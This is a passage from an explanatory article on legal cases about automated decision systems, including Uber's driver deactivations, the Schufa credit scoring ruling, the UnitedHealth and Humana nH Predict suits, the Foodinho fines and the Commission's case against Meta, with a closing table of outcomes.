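Metikoš calls the result a partial victory, because the court limited this right to decisions without meaningful human involvement. If two employees had properly examined a driver's file, the driver might not be entitled to learn how the software scored it. That is a weakness, because the score could be just as wrong after such a review, and the driver would have less chance of finding out. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice strengthened the right by holding, in an Austrian case, that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, and that a regulator or court should weigh any claim of trade secrecy.

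Uber did not provide the information in time. On October 5, 2023, an Amsterdam court found that it owed penalties of €4,000 a day, which had reached €584,000, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023). The penalties were for withholding the explanation and did not compensate drivers for income they lost when Uber closed their accounts.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a credit score that Schufa, a German credit agency, had supplied to a bank, which then refused the applicant a loan. Schufa argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to a company even when the person who formally refuses the applicant works for another one.

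### Patients who win and have to appeal again

nH Predict, a more complex system, compares a patient with similar earlier patients to estimate how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital, for instance in a nursing home. In *Estate of Lokken*, patients and the families of patients who died are suing UnitedHealth, the patients' Medicare Advantage insurer. They allege that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgment and threatened to fire employees who deviated from the estimates.

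The plaintiffs allege that over 90 per cent of claim denials and over 80 per cent of preauthorization denials were reversed on appeal, and that UnitedHealth therefore knew the tool was inaccurate. These are still allegations, which the US District Court for the District of Minnesota had to assume were true when it decided whether the case could continue (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). The complaint also says that about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. That is far below the 11.5 per cent appeal rate for Medicare Advantage prior authorizations, so the 0.2 per cent figure may not describe these patients well.

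On the plaintiffs' figures, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which are little evidence about the other 9,980 denials. In September 2026, social media posts presented the 90 per cent reversal rate as the tool's error rate and treated the story as new. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, pointed out that it was nearly three years old.

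More seriously, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth immediately issued new denials to patients who had won their appeals, so that they had to start again. If each appeal has an independent 90 per cent chance of success, a patient who has to appeal five times in a row has a 59 per cent chance of winning all five (0.9⁵). Filing five appeals is also hard for someone recovering from a serious illness.

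The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth paid the few claims that got close to the last stage of appeal. If so, the final appeal body never had the chance to examine how the company used the tool. Robo-debt continued for a similar reason, since each successful appeal settled only that person's case.

Because of these allegations, the court let the patients sue even though none of them had completed every stage of the Medicare appeals process, as is normally required. It waived the requirement because the alleged conduct made the process futile and because patients who went without care could suffer harm that later payment would not undo. This preliminary decision concerned only access to the court, which did not decide whether UnitedHealth had sabotaged appeals.

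Federal Medicare law then blocked five of the seven claims, including insurance bad faith. The two remaining claims are breach of contract and breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith. Both depend on a sentence in UnitedHealth's insurance documents promising that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions. An insurer that had promised less might have avoided both claims, which unfortunately gives competitors a reason to reword their documents.

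The court summarised UnitedHealth's position in 2024 as a denial that it used nH Predict at all. UnitedHealth's later argument is narrower. It calls the idea that the tool makes coverage decisions a "faulty premise", according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* of March 9, 2026. UnitedHealth's sister company Optum describes nH Predict as a support tool for planning care and says that physicians decide, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. This defence is much like Uber's, and whether it succeeds will probably also depend on what the physicians did with individual files.

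The March order should produce evidence on that, because it requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how it developed and used the tool, how it rewarded and disciplined the staff who recommended care, and how much money it expected to save. The company does not have to reveal the source code. The order also cites a 2024 Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using the tool and the contractor behind it. The increase is consistent with the patients' account but does not by itself show that the new denials were wrong.

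UnitedHealth must also disclose documents on how its internal AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. If they show that the board tested the tool and checked that physicians could overrule it, UnitedHealth will have better evidence than a general description of its process. The documents will help the patients if they show that the board saw the reversal rates and did nothing.

The plaintiffs want damages for what they overpaid in premiums. On this theory, members paid for decisions by doctors and got something cheaper, so even a member who was never refused a claim could recover damages. This avoids the difficult question of whether a proper review would have changed each decision. UnitedHealth has tried to add a defence that courts may not second-guess prices filed with a regulator. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) argues that the company waited too long to raise it.

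No court has yet allowed the patients to sue as a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) sets a deadline of December 31, 2026, for their request and a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027.

Humana faces a suit in Kentucky over the same tool, with similar allegations about reversals and repeated denials. In August 2025 the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025) dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The Minnesota court thought the contract claims arose from the refusal of benefits, so patients needed a waiver. The Kentucky court instead thought patients could prove these claims without showing that any refusal was wrong, because their complaint was that they paid for an individual assessment and didn't get one. If other courts agree with the Kentucky court, patients will find it easier to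 sue over a poor process, even when they cannot show that it produced the wrong result.

### Fines for missing appeals and explanations

European regulators have come closer to penalising a bad appeals process directly. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the local subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho scored its couriers partly on customer ratings and how they handled orders, and let those with higher scores choose their shifts first. The authority rejected the company's argument that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions did not apply. It found that Foodinho had no procedure for couriers to get human intervention, give their view or contest a decision, including one to exclude them from work.

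The missing appeal was one of several violations, so no one can say how much of the €2.6 million fine was for it. A Milan court annulled the fine, but Italy's highest court set that judgment aside in 2023.

The authority fined Foodinho again in November 2024, for €5 million. It had opened the investigation after a courier died in a road accident in Florence and the company sent him an automatic message closing his account for breaking its terms. A person checking his file would have prevented that message. The authority again found that Foodinho had not given couriers a proper way to have a person review automated decisions. It also found other violations, such as sharing couriers' location data.

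Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025. The company had used software to reject credit card applications from people with good credit, and failed to explain the reasons properly when the applicants asked. The fine was for this failure to explain, which leaves an applicant with little to dispute on appeal. The commissioner reduced the fine because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures.

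The European Commission's case against Meta, opened in April 2024 under the Digital Services Act, concerns the appeal process itself. In preliminary findings published in October 2025, the Commission said that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or evidence when they appealed against a moderation decision. Meta uses both software and human moderators, but the complaint would apply equally to both, because even an excellent reviewer cannot consider evidence that users have no way to submit.

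Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its reporting and appeals processes to comply. Preliminary findings are a formal accusation, and the company can reply before the Commission decides. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, or nearly $10 billion on Meta's 2024 revenue. The Commission probably wouldn't fine Meta that much over an appeal form, but even a small fraction of it would cost far more than adding a text box and an upload button.

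### What the deployers were liable for

| Case | System | Human review | Main ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS (*Bauserman*) | Fixed rules | None before most accusations | Lack of due process | Settled for $20 million, approved January 2024 |
| Robo-debt | Simple averaging | Tribunal, whose rulings the government did not apply to other cases | No legal basis for the debts | Settled for A$112 million in 2021 and up to A$548.5 million more in June 2026 |
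| Uber | Dozens of fraud rules | Two employees, no contact with three drivers | Solely automated decisions and withheld information | Ruling in April 2023; €584,000 in penalties by October 2023 |
| Ola | Predictive fraud score | No meaningful involvement shown | Withheld information | Ordered in April 2023 to explain |
| UnitedHealth (*Lokken*) | Predictive model | Physicians, whose role is in dispute | Alleged breach of contract | No trial yet; class request due December 31, 2026 |
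| Humana | The same predictive model | Also in dispute | Alleged breach of contract, among other claims | Part of the case allowed to continue in August 2025 |
| Foodinho | Scoring algorithm | No proper way to get a human review | Missing appeal, among other violations | Fined €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024 |
| Hamburg lender | Automated credit decisions, method not public | Not the issue in the case | Missing explanation | Fined €492,000 in September 2025 |
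| Meta | Machine learning and human moderators | Appeals without room for evidence | Alleged defect in the appeal | Preliminary findings in October 2025 |

The two systems that led to the largest settlements used fixed rules and simple arithmetic, so a deployer could still face a large settlement even if its software is too simple to count as AI. Machine learning is central to the cases against UnitedHealth and Humana, but neither company has yet been found liable.

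Six of the nine cases ended in a settlement, a fine or a ruling against the deployer. Foodinho's was the only one of these in which the lack of an appeal was itself a ground for liability, and the authority found other violations too. In Uber's case, the court treated the failure to hear the drivers as a sign that no person had really decided. The MiDAS claimants also complained that they had no fair chance to be heard, but the state settled before a court could rule on that complaint. The Commission's case against Meta could become the first of the nine in which a deployer pays specifically because its appeals process was too weak.

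None of these deployers escaped liability by showing that it had tested its system carefully, but none relied mainly on that defence, so the cases don't settle whether it could work. Uber relied on its review procedure, Michigan argued about deadlines and damages, and the Australian government had ignored the advice that should have stopped it.
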